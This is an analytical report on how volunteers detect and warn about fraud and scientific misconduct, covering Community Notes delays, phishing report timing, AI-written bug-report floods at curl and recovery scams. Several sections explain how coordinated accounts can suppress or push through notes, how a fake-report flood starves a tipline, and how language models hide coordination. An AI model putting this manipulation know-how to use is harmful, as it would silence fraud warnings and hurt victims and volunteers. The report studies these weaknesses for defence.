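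Chatbots have made this method less useful because they can reword a paragraph without producing nonsense, but they sometimes leave other traces. In 2023 Cabanac found the words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, in a physics paper. The authors admitted using the chatbot to help write the manuscript, and the publisher decided to retract the paper because they hadn't disclosed this.

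AI-written text has become too common to be good evidence of fraud. In a 2025 paper on "excess vocabulary", Dmitry Kobak and colleagues compared word use in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024. Many of these authors were probably honest researchers who wanted help with their English.

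Mass-produced studies leave a different pattern. In 2025, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues reported on simple, formulaic papers that used NHANES, an American health survey with free public data, typically to link one factor to one disease. They found about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024, and suspected that AI tools and paper mills had contributed. Readers could easily miss the problem in a single paper, which may contain real data and a correct calculation. Comparing hundreds of the papers shows that their authors probably tried many combinations and reported those that looked significant.

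Journals retract only some of the papers that volunteers flag. Partly using volunteers' lists of suspected paper-mill papers, Reese Richardson and colleagues found in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (2025) that the number of suspected papers was doubling every 1.5 years, while retractions were doubling every 3.3 years. At those rates, suspected papers would increase 16-fold in six years and retractions only about 3.5-fold. The researchers estimated that journals would eventually retract about a quarter of suspected paper-mill papers.

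The share of suspected papers that journals act on doesn't measure the volunteers' accuracy. Some of the papers journals leave alone may be genuine, but journals also fail to act on fraudulent ones because investigations are slow, authors object and editors have other work.

### How mushroom pickers recognised AI-made guidebooks

Some AI-made goods are dangerous in ways that only people with subject knowledge will notice. In August 2023, 404 Media reported that foraging guides apparently written by AI were on sale on Amazon. The New York Mycological Society, a club for mushroom enthusiasts, warned the public to buy books only from known authors and foragers, because a mistake could be fatal.

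The Guardian then showed samples from several books to Leon Frey, a foraging guide in Cornwall. He noticed that they recommended identifying mushrooms by smell and taste, which could encourage a beginner to taste a poisonous one. One book also discussed picking lion's mane, a species that British law protects. Amazon removed some of the books.

The newspaper also ran four samples through a commercial detector, which rated all of them as AI-written but couldn't show that the advice was dangerous. Crochet enthusiasts can also find faults in AI-made patterns that a detector can't, since they can count the stitches and see that the instructions won't produce the toy in the picture. Unlike the forensic experts, these hobbyists often need only the product's description or a few sample pages.

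### Wrong accusations, lawsuits and exhaustion

Tracing a photograph's source can lead people to the wrong person. Frontline's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) reports that romance scammers have used pictures of Hunter Bigham, a furniture sales executive in Mississippi, for more than eight years. Journalists found 177 Facebook accounts with his photographs under variants of a single false name. Many victims search for the man in the pictures after realising they have lost their money, and eventually find Bigham. At the peak, up to 15 contacted him in a day.

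Some victims think the man in the stolen photographs is the scammer. They have threatened him and his family, and one promised to destroy his son's career. A reverse image search had presumably led some of them to the right man, but they wrongly assumed that he had also sent the messages. The same mistake is easy to make with a deepfake of someone who isn't famous, such as the surgeon in the lipedema advertisement. Volunteers who publish stolen photographs therefore need to make clear that the person shown is a victim.

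A mistaken public accusation over an innocent error may also damage a researcher's career long before a university finishes its inquiry. It is unclear how often this happens, because most PubPeer comments have no final verdict and so nobody can calculate the site's false-positive rate.

People who make well-founded accusations face risks too. The blog Data Colada published evidence of irregular data in papers by Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor who denies fabricating data. In 2023 she sued Harvard and the three academics who run the blog for $25 million. A judge dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024, but by then the bloggers had spent a year defending themselves, and supporters had donated more than $370,000 for their legal costs.

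ZachXBT also needed donations after the entrepreneur Jeffrey Huang sued for defamation in 2023 over an article about Huang's cryptocurrency projects. Supporters gave more than $1 million. Huang dropped the case after ZachXBT revised the article. Most volunteers couldn't raise that much, so even a weak lawsuit might persuade them to delete an accurate warning.

Investigators also face retaliation outside the courts. After Bik criticised papers by the French microbiologist Didier Raoult, Raoult filed a criminal complaint accusing her of harassment and blackmail, and one of his colleagues posted her address on Twitter. People who trace organised scammers have more reason to fear violence, which helps explain why ZachXBT uses a pseudonym.

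The work can be distressing. A human rights group once sent the Force footage so graphic that some experts chose not to watch it and relied on the software's results. Several tools agreed in this case, but these experts skipped the human check that had corrected the software in the Georgian protest case.

All these groups depend on a small number of people. WITNESS invited new members through its *Expression of interest* form, but warned that expansion would depend on money and on its own and its partners' capacity. Bik left a paid job in 2019 to look for duplicated images full-time, and lives on consulting, speaking fees and donations. If she stopped, journals would lose far more reports than if an average PubPeer commenter stopped.

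Payment can keep such people working, but it can also affect which cases they choose. In December 2025 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute agreed to pay $15 million to settle claims about manipulated images in research funded by the American government. Sholto David, the biologist who brought the case after finding many of the images, was due to receive about $2.6 million. Rewards like this come from recovered public money, so they give investigators no incentive to examine papers the government didn't fund.

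### How these groups guard against mistakes

The most common precaution is to have more than one person or team examine the evidence. When the camp of Ghanaian politician Matthew Opoku Prempeh dismissed an embarrassing video as a deepfake, several of the Force's teams examined it. Agunwa and Cobbinah report that none of them found evidence of AI manipulation. Two teams also ran detection software, which found none either.

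The teams' conclusions were less independent than they appear, because every team also argued that AI couldn't yet make a full-body deepfake that stayed synchronised from several angles. If that assumption had been wrong, all the teams could have made the same mistake. The assumption was reasonable for a video from 2024, but investigators can't keep relying on it as video generators improve.

Publishing the evidence lets outsiders catch this kind of error. The Indian unit explains in its reports how it reached its conclusions. PubPeer asks commenters to rely on publicly verifiable information and lets authors reply. A comment that two images appear identical is easier to check than an accusation of fraud, and safer to make if the explanation turns out to be innocent. Anonymity protects PubPeer's commenters from retaliation but also makes malicious ones harder to hold responsible.

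People who trace scammers can't always publish their evidence, because publishing it could warn the suspect or expose a source. In the bitcoin case, ZachXBT waited until after the arrests to publish, which gave the FBI a chance to check the identification first. Volunteers whose cases don't interest the police have no such check. If they name the wrong person, the mistake may not be discovered until that person starts receiving threats.

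## How fast volunteer warnings arrive compared with the fraud

ZachXBT could wait a month for arrests because the aim was to find thieves who already had the money. But a warning can protect the next victim only if it arrives before that person pays.

Whether a volunteer warning arrives in time depends on when the first target sees the fraud, when somebody first reports it, when the system reaches a verdict, when the warning becomes public, and when a company acts on it. On public posts, the first report is usually quick. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of more than 2.2 million posts on X, in which 99.3% of misleading posts drew debunking replies within two hours. Community notes, which need agreement among contributors, took 24.29 hours on average to appear.

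In private conversations, the first report is often the slowest step because targets don't make one until they have doubts, and a faster verdict can't make up for that delay.

### How quickly different frauds take money

The best measurements of speed are for phishing. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied a year of visits to fake pages imitating a large financial company. Many of these pages loaded logos or other files from the real company's servers, so the company could see the visits. On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last. Security services detected a site about nine hours after the first victim arrived, by which time 63% of the victims had visited.

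When criminals used a victim's account, the fraudulent transaction came an average of 5.19 days after the victim visited the phishing site, though the earliest came within an hour. Someone who enters a password at noon and reads a warning that evening will often have time to change it. This delay doesn't help someone who has sent a bank transfer directly to a scammer.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour over five months for *7 Days Later*, the newest large study of phishing lifetimes. Half went offline within 5.46 hours of appearing in an industry feed, but the mean lifetime was 54 hours because some lasted for weeks. The median lifetime was 1.76 hours for pages imitating the US Postal Service and 8.68 hours for those imitating Facebook. These figures exclude the time before the feed listed each address, so they don't show that phishing has become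 faster since Oest's study.

Lee and colleagues also found that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for sites that changed once. They conclude that changing a page helps it survive. That may be true, but part of the difference comes from how the changes were recorded. A program that visits every half hour needs at least 50 hours to record 100 changes, so a site that lasted less than 50 hours could not have been in the first group.

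Typical phishing sites also account for few of the victims. In Oest's data, the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and one campaign ran for 259 days. A warning that takes two days would come too late for most phishing sites but could still protect many people from the largest attacks.

Published estimates of how long the websites in scam text messages last vary widely. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) found a median lifetime of 118 days for web domains in texts that people had forwarded to 7726, a number for reporting scam messages. An earlier study that the paper cites found a median of 0.53 hours. The two studies probably measured different things, since a domain can stay active long after the fraudulent page on it has gone. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between the registration of a malicious domain and its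 appearance on a blocklist, but fraudsters may leave a domain unused for much of that time.

Comparable figures for fake advertisements and romance scams are scarce. An advertisement can bring in victims for as long as the platform shows it, which may be days or, as with Amron's lipedema video, months. A romance scam can also last for months. A warning that reached the target 15 hours into a three-month scam would arrive before 1% of that time had passed.

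### How long a community note takes

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues measured delays for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. *Beyond the Crowd* did the same for English-language health notes up to August 2025.

| Notes | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | Note written | Note rated helpful | 6.2 hours | 21.7 hours |
| All subjects | Post published | First helpful note | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours |
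| Health | Post published | First note written | 10.4 hours | not given |
| Health | First note written | First verdict, helpful or not | 7.2 hours | not given |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of notes take days. The first note took more than 49 hours for a tenth of the health posts, and the verdict took more than 76 hours for a tenth of the notes. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the longer contributors waited before writing a note, the less likely it was to become public.

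Except for the time to the first health note, the delays in the table cover only notes that got a verdict, and about 88% of the health notes never got one. If the notes that were never published were included, the median wait for publication would be infinite.

Volunteer warnings don't necessarily arrive faster in emergencies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, sampled popular false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024. According to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, only 10% of these claims received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

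None of these studies gives a separate delay for notes on scams. That delay is probably longer than average, because scam notes tend to be short of ratings.

The delays may also have changed since. X began testing a new way of scoring notes in November 2025, a change that a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) attributes to criticism that notes came too late. But *Community Notes Across Platforms* reports that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that total ratings grew by only about 3%. Unless the new scoring needs fewer ratings per note, more notes will have to wait longer.

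#### Where the figure of 14 days comes from

DDIA's *A Deep Dive into X's Community Notes* reports that notes took an average of 14 days to go from submission to publication in early 2025. This is about 15 times Razuvayevskaya's average of 21.7 hours for nearly the same step. Both figures are means, so the gap can't be explained by one study using a mean and the other a median.

The two measurements probably end at different points. DDIA refers to publication "in a definite way", and X locks a note's status two weeks after somebody writes it, so the 14 days are probably the time until the status became final. Readers could have seen many of these notes for most of that period.

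DDIA's 2022 figure of more than 100 days fits this explanation. X introduced the two-week lock in January 2023 and applied it to older notes at the same time. A note from the summer of 2022 would have waited months for its final status, even if it had appeared under the post within a day. Much of the fall from 100 days to 14, which DDIA treats as a large improvement in speed, may just reflect the new rule.

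### What a late note still achieves

According to earlier research that Laprevotte cites, notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how notes affect the remaining engagement.

The study tracked 40,078 posts between March and June 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. To estimate what would have happened to each noted post without its note, the researchers combined posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They weighted these posts so that their combined views, likes, replies and reposts had grown in the same way as the noted post's before its note appeared.

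| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Timing accounts for most of the gap between the columns. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post reduced its total reposts by 24.9%. The reduction was 12.3% for notes that took 12 to 23 hours, 4.3% for 23 to 47 hours, and 0.1% for anything slower. After the slowest notes, views grew 13.6% more than expected and replies 27% more, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post. The posts in these groups may have differed in other ways, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

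The 5.5% figure measures engagement rather than money lost. It could understate the benefit of notes, because somebody who sees a fake investment offer, reads the note and keeps their savings still counts as a view. It could also overstate the benefit if the people most likely to pay tend to respond in the first hour. Notes reduce reposts more than other kinds of engagement, but a scammer who buys an audience hardly needs reposts. Posts with few reposts before the note sometimes spread slightly more after it, which is a concern for warnings about scammers' new accounts.

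### How much money an earlier warning saves

If a fraud takes $1,000 an hour for 24 hours and a warning stops all later payments, a warning after *t* hours saves $1,000 × (24 − *t*). In the last column of the table, the total is still $24,000, but the rate of loss starts higher and halves every eight hours.

| Warning appears after | Saved if takings are constant | Saved if takings halve every eight hours |
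|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $23,000 (96%) | $21,700 (91%) |
| 6 hours | $18,000 (75%) | $12,900 (54%) |
| 15 hours | $9,000 (38%) | $4,000 (17%) |

The last column is closer to what Oest and colleagues observed. In that column, 62% of the money is gone by the ninth hour, and in their data 63% of victims had visited by about then. If the fraud took money at a constant rate, 38% would be gone by the ninth hour.

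The 15-hour row is close to the median time from a post to its first helpful note. The six-hour row is about how long rating alone would take if somebody wrote the note as soon as the post appeared. An AI note writer can write almost that quickly, but getting from six hours to one would depend mostly on faster rating.

Some people never see a warning or don't believe it. If that is true of half the remaining victims, all the savings halve, and the 15-hour warning in the last column prevents only about 8% of the loss.

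### How quickly employees report suspicious email

A company can act much faster than a social network because its IT department can remove a message from every inbox after a single report. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested this at a large company with a button for reporting suspicious email. The employees were salaried, but reporting was voluntary. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 people.

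About 10% of the reports came within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, 8 to 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably come within five minutes. If each report independently has a 10% chance of coming that quickly, the probability of at least one is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight, so the five-minute estimate holds for the upper end of their range. With eight reports, the probability of at least one within half an hour is at least 94%.

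The reports were 68% accurate, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report. Judging by the study's counts, these rates include the simulated phishing emails, which made up most of the reports and raised the accuracy. Employees also reported 7,191 other emails, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, leaving 1,289 (18%) that were malicious.

The company could tolerate so many false alarms because software rechecked every report. Staff had to decide only 689 cases in 15 months, about 1.5 a day. Employees also reported at a steady rate throughout.

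A later study, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), used a more directly useful measure, whether anyone reported an email before anyone clicked on it. Rozema and Davis sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. A report came first in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group. In the rest, roughly half or more, even the fastest report would have been too late for somebody.

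Whether a report comes before the first click depends partly on how common reporting is. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 simulated emails sent between 2016 and 2020, of which employees clicked on 12.47% and reported 5.62%. If clicks and reports were equally quick, a report would come first about 31% of the time. On the same assumption, a report would come first more often at Lain's company, where employees reported about 9% of the simulated emails and clicked on 5.67%.

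### When one report protects the next target

An early report can protect people who would otherwise receive the same message later, though it can't help someone who has already clicked. In the last five months of Lain's study, employees reported real phishing emails 918 times. By searching for similar messages, the researchers linked these reports to 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails, or about 31 emails per report. The company couldn't have stopped all of them, because the search covered a 20-day window around each report and some emails had presumably arrived before the report was made.

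According to Slaughter and colleagues, X now does something similar with notes by automatically attaching an existing note to other posts with the same image or link. A note that took 15 hours to appear under the first post can therefore reach readers of the next one much sooner.

This protection depends on the fraudster reusing something. Suppose that 1,000 people receive a fraudulent email one after another, that each has a 5.62% chance of reporting it, and that the first report blocks every later copy at once. On average, about 18 people will have received the email by the time of the first report, and the other 982 are safe. If the fraudster writes several versions and a report blocks only its own version, the expected number of people it protects is

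*n* − (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*) / *r*,

where *n* is the number of people who get that version and *r* is the chance that each of them reports it.

| Versions of the email | Recipients of each version | People protected in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 982 |
| 10 | 100 | 823 |
| 100 | 10 | 218 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

Sending ten versions of an email barely helps the fraudster, but sending a hundred, which a chatbot can write in minutes, leaves most targets exposed. Defenders would do worse in practice, because fraudsters send many emails at once and blocking takes time.

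AI can change the wording of a message much more easily than the rest of the operation. If all 1,000 versions ask for payment to the same bank account, a report that leads the bank to close that account protects everyone who hasn't paid yet. Volunteers can therefore protect more people by reporting the payment details and the full link than by sending only a screenshot of the text.

Links are a less dependable way to identify a fraud than accounts. Only about 4% of the phishing emails that Oest and colleagues matched to a site contained the address of the final page. The others sent the victim through at least one redirect, so blocking the visible link might leave the page reachable by other routes. Lee and colleagues describe a campaign imitating Instagram that changed its redirect addresses nine times in 24 hours. At that rate, an address lasts less than three hours on average, and a warning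 that names only the address will usually be out of date before a community note could appear.

Extra reports also stop helping once the company that can take a site down knows about it. *INFERMAL* (2025) reported 768 phishing domains to the registrars that had sold them. Those domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for domains it hadn't reported. The registrars may already have been getting the addresses from automated feeds, in which case a volunteer's report would save time only for a site that the feeds had missed.

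## How fraudsters and organised groups can manipulate volunteer systems

Fraudsters can attack a volunteer system as well as try to act faster than it can respond. They may want to suppress a true warning, get a false one published, exhaust the volunteers, or find new victims among the people who come for help. In many of these attacks, one actor controls many fake accounts and uses them to pass for independent people, which defeats the main reason for asking a crowd. The best evidence comes from political notes and software security, so applying it to fraud takes some guesswork.

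### Suppressing a true warning

A scammer often needs to hide a warning for only a day, because most victims of a phishing page arrive within hours. On X, the simplest way to do this is to rate the Community Note "not helpful".

The invented note on the crypto post just reached the 0.40 threshold with 18 ratings and an average surplus of 0.6. One "not helpful" rating from a contributor with average generosity and no leaning either way would have a surplus of −0.2 and lower the score to 0.38, too low for the note to stay public. It would take three more typical supporters to restore it. Five hostile ratings would raise the number of supporters needed from 18 to 33. If a quarter of the people who rated the note were hostile, it could not reach the threshold however many people rated it. These calculations hold the rest of the formula fixed. In practice, X's software would gradually identify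 contributors who habitually rate notes "not helpful" as harsh and give their ratings less weight.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (November 2025), Truong and colleagues tested how many hostile raters it would take to do this across the whole system. They used simulated data because nobody knows which real raters are honest or which real notes deserve to appear. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, assigned each note a true helpfulness and each rater a true outlook, and ran X's published code on about 1.84 million simulated ratings. The hostile raters rated bad notes honestly, but rated notes that deserved publication as an honest rater would rate bad ones.

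If bad raters attack every helpful note, the system publishes only unhelpful notes once they make up about 12% of all raters. If they attack only notes from one side of the outlook scale, they can hide all of that side's helpful notes once they make up about 20% of raters, while the other side's notes appear as usual. When honest raters are polarised or choose which notes to rate according to their side, as few as 5% of raters can hide nine in ten of the targeted notes.

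X tries to filter out bad raters by dropping the ratings of anyone who agrees with the eventual outcome less than two thirds of the time. This works while bad raters are rare, because their ratings often conflict with the outcome. Once they make up more than about 12% of raters, they begin to decide the outcome themselves, so their ratings match it and the filter doesn't remove them.

The simulation makes the strong assumptions that bad raters always know which notes are good and that a single number captures each rater's outlook. The simulated system also hid 30% to 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest.

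The simulation's percentages are a poor guide to how many accounts a scammer would need. X's data from June 2025 include 1,153,498 raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts and 20% about 231,000. A government might pay for that many to silence one political side. But the bad raters in the simulation come across their targets by chance. A real group can go straight to the notes it wants to hide, and on a note with 20 ratings, four accounts would make up 20% of the raters.

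Indicator found a real group of this kind with only five accounts. During the 2024 British election, the accounts defended 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others tied to the Conservative Party. They wrote that no note was needed, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. An unusually large share of the visible notes later disappeared.

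The 97% figure counts the notes the group opposed, whether or not they were removed, and some of its objections were right. Nobody knows who ran the accounts. Other Conservative supporters presumably disliked the same notes, so the five accounts may not have caused all the losses. Still, they make up only about one in 230,000 of X's raters, which suggests a small group can have an effect if it concentrates on a few posts. Scammers might find it even easier to suppress notes about their scams, because such notes usually have fewer supporters to outvote.

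Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in publication. In their simulation, the share of targeted notes that X published fell from about 20% with no bad raters to about 1% when bad raters exceeded a fifth of the total. To spot this, an auditor has to know which notes belong together, and X's estimates of a note's political outlook can be inaccurate. Fraud may be easier to monitor because warnings can be grouped by the website or wallet address they mention.

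### Getting a false warning published

A false warning can damage an honest competitor or discredit someone who exposed a scam. For example, a note under a genuine warning could falsely claim that the accused firm is licensed and that the accuser is a former employee with a grudge.

The bridging algorithm blocks manipulation by accounts that share an outlook, but X infers outlook entirely from their ratings. An account that consistently rates like a conservative counts as conservative, whoever controls it. If one person's accounts appear to come from opposing sides, their joint support for a note will look like agreement between people who usually disagree.

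In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used X's public data from January 2025 to measure how serious this weakness is. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, so they could get the problem fixed but also had an interest in how it looked. The researchers tested manipulation only in simulation, not on the live site. Their 100 simulated accounts took positions on both sides of the outlook scale, from −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers also estimated how many notes less than two weeks old could pass the 0.40 threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings.

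| Note's score before the attack | Vulnerable, at positions the simulated accounts reached | Vulnerable, at any position found among real raters |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rejected) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (everything under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main result is that attackers could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes (those in the lower half) over the threshold. That figure is for the wider range of positions, and it falls to 7.0% at the positions the accounts reached. Most of the vulnerable notes in that half weren't far below the median. The table implies that about 20% of notes scoring between 0.13 and 0.24 were vulnerable, compared with 1% of those below 0.13.

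"Lower-quality" here means low-scoring, not necessarily false. X's formula pulls the score of any note with few ratings towards zero, so the lower half includes accurate notes that hardly anyone has rated. The 10.7% is therefore not the share of false notes that attackers could publish. With fewer than ten ratings, they couldn't get any note published that honest raters had clearly rejected.

Selvam and colleagues also found that, in rare cases, a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. The software in effect draws a line through the ratings, arranged by the raters' outlook, and takes the line's height at the neutral point as the score. A "not helpful" rating from someone with an extreme outlook can tilt the line so that it is higher at the neutral point. So a "not helpful" rating isn't always evidence of an attempt to suppress a note.

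#### What the study left out and what X changed

The calculation covers only the core formula. X has several other safeguards:

- It looks for accounts that vote together suspiciously often, and can discard their ratings or rescore notes without them.
- It rescores notes without the most active 0.1% of raters.
- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the outlook scale.

The four-rating minimum does little to stop an attacker who already has accounts on both sides. The check for joint voting is a bigger obstacle, especially if the attacker keeps using the same accounts.

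The calculation also stops when a note crosses the threshold, but a published note attracts more ratings, and honest contributors may vote it back below the threshold. That protection is probably weaker for a note on a little-known company, because few people will see it. Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. For example, the calculation uses an approximate method that can overstate the number of ratings needed.

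As part of the project, X added a check that uses ratings it requests from contributors, through notifications or a feed of notes that need help. The software rescores each note using only these ratings and withholds the note if the new score differs too much from the original. An attacker can still rate any note but can't choose which ones X asks about. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this kind of defence could multiply the cost of an attack by a hundred, based on a cost model rather than a count of attacks the check has stopped.

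#### False reports as a weapon

A fraudster can also report an honest seller, or a person who posted a warning, as a scammer. This is often easier than getting a false note published, because reports don't need agreement between opposing sides. If a platform automatically hides anything that 20 accounts have reported, an attacker with 20 accounts can hide an honest listing or a warning. The evidence for a scam report is often a screenshot of a conversation, which AI can fabricate.

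Few studies have measured how often false reports succeed. PhishTank's voters mistakenly listed 30 legitimate bank sites as phishing even though nobody was trying to fool them, so a deliberate attempt against a small shop could probably succeed. The shop would need to see the accusation and get a quick appeal, but showing it the evidence might reveal who complained. Platforms can also give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports proved correct. That would make false reports less effective, but it would give little weight to most victims, who may never have reported anything before.

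### Exhausting the volunteers

The clearest evidence of how machine-written submissions affect human reviewers comes from open-source security. Anyone can inspect open-source software for security flaws and report them, and a small group, often including volunteers, has to check each report. One such project is curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations.

Curl used to pay people who found security flaws. During 2025, it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, showed one that described a made-up function and a crash that never happened. Each report took up three or four of the security team's seven members, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours.

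Stenberg tried several defences, according to LWN, a news site about Linux. He added a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said payment had encouraged people to "make up 'problems' in bad faith".

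#### Accurate reports are also a burden

The invented reports have largely stopped, but the team is busier than before. In April 2026, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were confirmed security flaws, at least as high a share as before AI (Stenberg's blog post *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). By May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg post quoted in Willison, 2026). In October, about ten a day arrived for several days (Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026).

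Accurate reports can take more work than false ones, because someone has to understand the problem, decide whether it is dangerous and write a fix. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) rejects the common suggestion to disregard AI-written reports, because that would leave real flaws in place for attackers to find.

Curl was still under pressure at the start of December 2026. In November it received 45 findings at once from an AI scanner run by Anthropic. Stenberg wrote in his November 14 newsletter that five had proved to be security flaws and nearly all the others were ordinary bugs. A second batch of 25 arrived in the week of his December 5 newsletter, when the project already had 19 security flaws to announce with its next release, and the team put the batch aside until after that release.

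AI slop seems to affect large open-source projects most. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

Google's experience differs from curl's. On October 1, Google stopped accepting most reports under a programme that paid for flaws in its open-source products. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) says the "vast majority" of the automated reports contained invalid or invented information. Google was still offering money and curl wasn't, which may explain much of the difference. The two may also classify reports differently, since a report of a harmless bug is useful to curl but could reasonably count as invalid in a programme that pays only for security flaws.

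Producing reports costs much less than checking them. Stenberg's talk quotes a security company's example in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would cost $128,000, or about $400 for every dollar spent on the scan. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but even if the true checking cost were a tenth as high, it would still be about 40 times the cost of the scan.

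#### What a deliberate flood could do to a fraud tipline

The people who overloaded curl mostly wanted money or credit, or to help. A fraudster could overload a volunteer system on purpose by making its queue longer, without having to deceive anyone about a particular fraud. Suppose a tipline can check 100 messages a day and usually receives 80. If a scammer adds 300 plausible messages and the volunteers can't tell which ones are fake without checking them, they will reach only about 21 of the 80 genuine ones.

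The open-source projects have tried various defences. In other programmes, Google now gives more weight to proof, such as a file that reproduces the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Curl limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes. Since late October, it has also asked people to report minor flaws in public, where others can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but says the main maintainers are close to their limit.

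AI can also do some of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw AI findings were reduced to 99 checked reports for six projects. Whoever runs a scanner can therefore do most of the work of filtering its results. A hostile sender won't, so a fraud tipline would have to do the filtering itself.

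Not all of these defences suit fraud. Someone who has just had a frightening phone call can't supply a file that reproduces it. A public queue would expose victims' private conversations and show scammers which of their accounts were under suspicion. A limit on submissions is easier to adopt, since most people report only one or two frauds, but an attacker can get around it by using more accounts.

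Fraud volunteers also can't ignore outside reports as easily as programmers can. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that software projects owe security reporters less than they used to, because the projects can run the same AI tools on their own code and get similar results. Volunteers who ignore a report about a private conversation have no tool that would let them find that conversation themselves.

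### Preying on people who ask for help

Recovery scammers approach people who have already lost money and offer to get it back for a fee. Fraudsters call this "reloading" (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Scammers can easily find these victims on help forums, where people post how much they lost, how it happened and how badly they want the money back.

In July 2026 the FBI warned about people impersonating staff of IC3, its complaint centre. They create fake profiles, join online groups for fraud victims and claim to represent the FBI, according to SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026). Some use AI-made videos of senior FBI officials to send people to fake complaint sites.

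An imitation reporting site can look just like the real one except for a slightly different web address. The FBI's September 2025 alert says such sites collect names, home addresses, phone numbers and bank details. They also reduce the number of real reports, because victims who fill in the form think they have told the authorities. Many victims are unsure where to report, so they could easily end up on the wrong site.

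Other fraudsters pretend to be lawyers. In June 2024 the FBI described fictitious law firms that contacted victims of cryptocurrency scams and claimed to have received details of their cases from the FBI or another agency. Mentioning the original scam makes the firm convincing, but the fraudster may know about it from the victim's own post or because they committed it.

Scammers can approach victims who have run out of official options. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes a widower, Simon, who lost $800,000 to someone he had met online and still owed $185,000 he had borrowed. He tried to report it to the police and the FBI, without result. Another scammer then offered to connect him with the Secret Service in return for more money. It is unclear how this scammer found him.

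The best defence is a rule that victims can apply without judging whether a person or video is genuine. IC3 never charges to recover money and has no social media accounts, so any IC3 agent who messages a victim on Facebook is an impostor. Forums can show this rule beside every new post and stop new members from sending private messages. Such restrictions also affect genuine helpers, because a real investigator who offers to trace a scammer looks much like a recovery scammer and may also charge a fee.

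### How language models make fake accounts cheaper

Making a fake account look like a real person used to take a lot of work. If an account needs one believable post a day for six months, and each post takes a person two minutes, that is six hours of work, or about $100 at $17 an hour. A cheap phone plan for the same six months costs about $18, based on Selvam's estimate of $3 a month. A language model cuts the cost of writing the posts to almost nothing but doesn't change the cost of the phone plan.

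Language models also remove clues that accounts are coordinated. The five accounts in the British election sometimes posted identical text, which anybody can search for. A model could have worded every objection differently and given each account its own interests and style, but the accounts would still have voted against the same notes.

The writing work that a language model saves matters most where people judge an account by what it posts. In a forum for fraud victims, a model can answer each new post with sympathetic remarks about that person's case, and a second account can thank the "recovery agent" who supposedly helped it. The saving matters less for rating notes on X, because raters don't have to write anything.

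### What the defences cost honest volunteers

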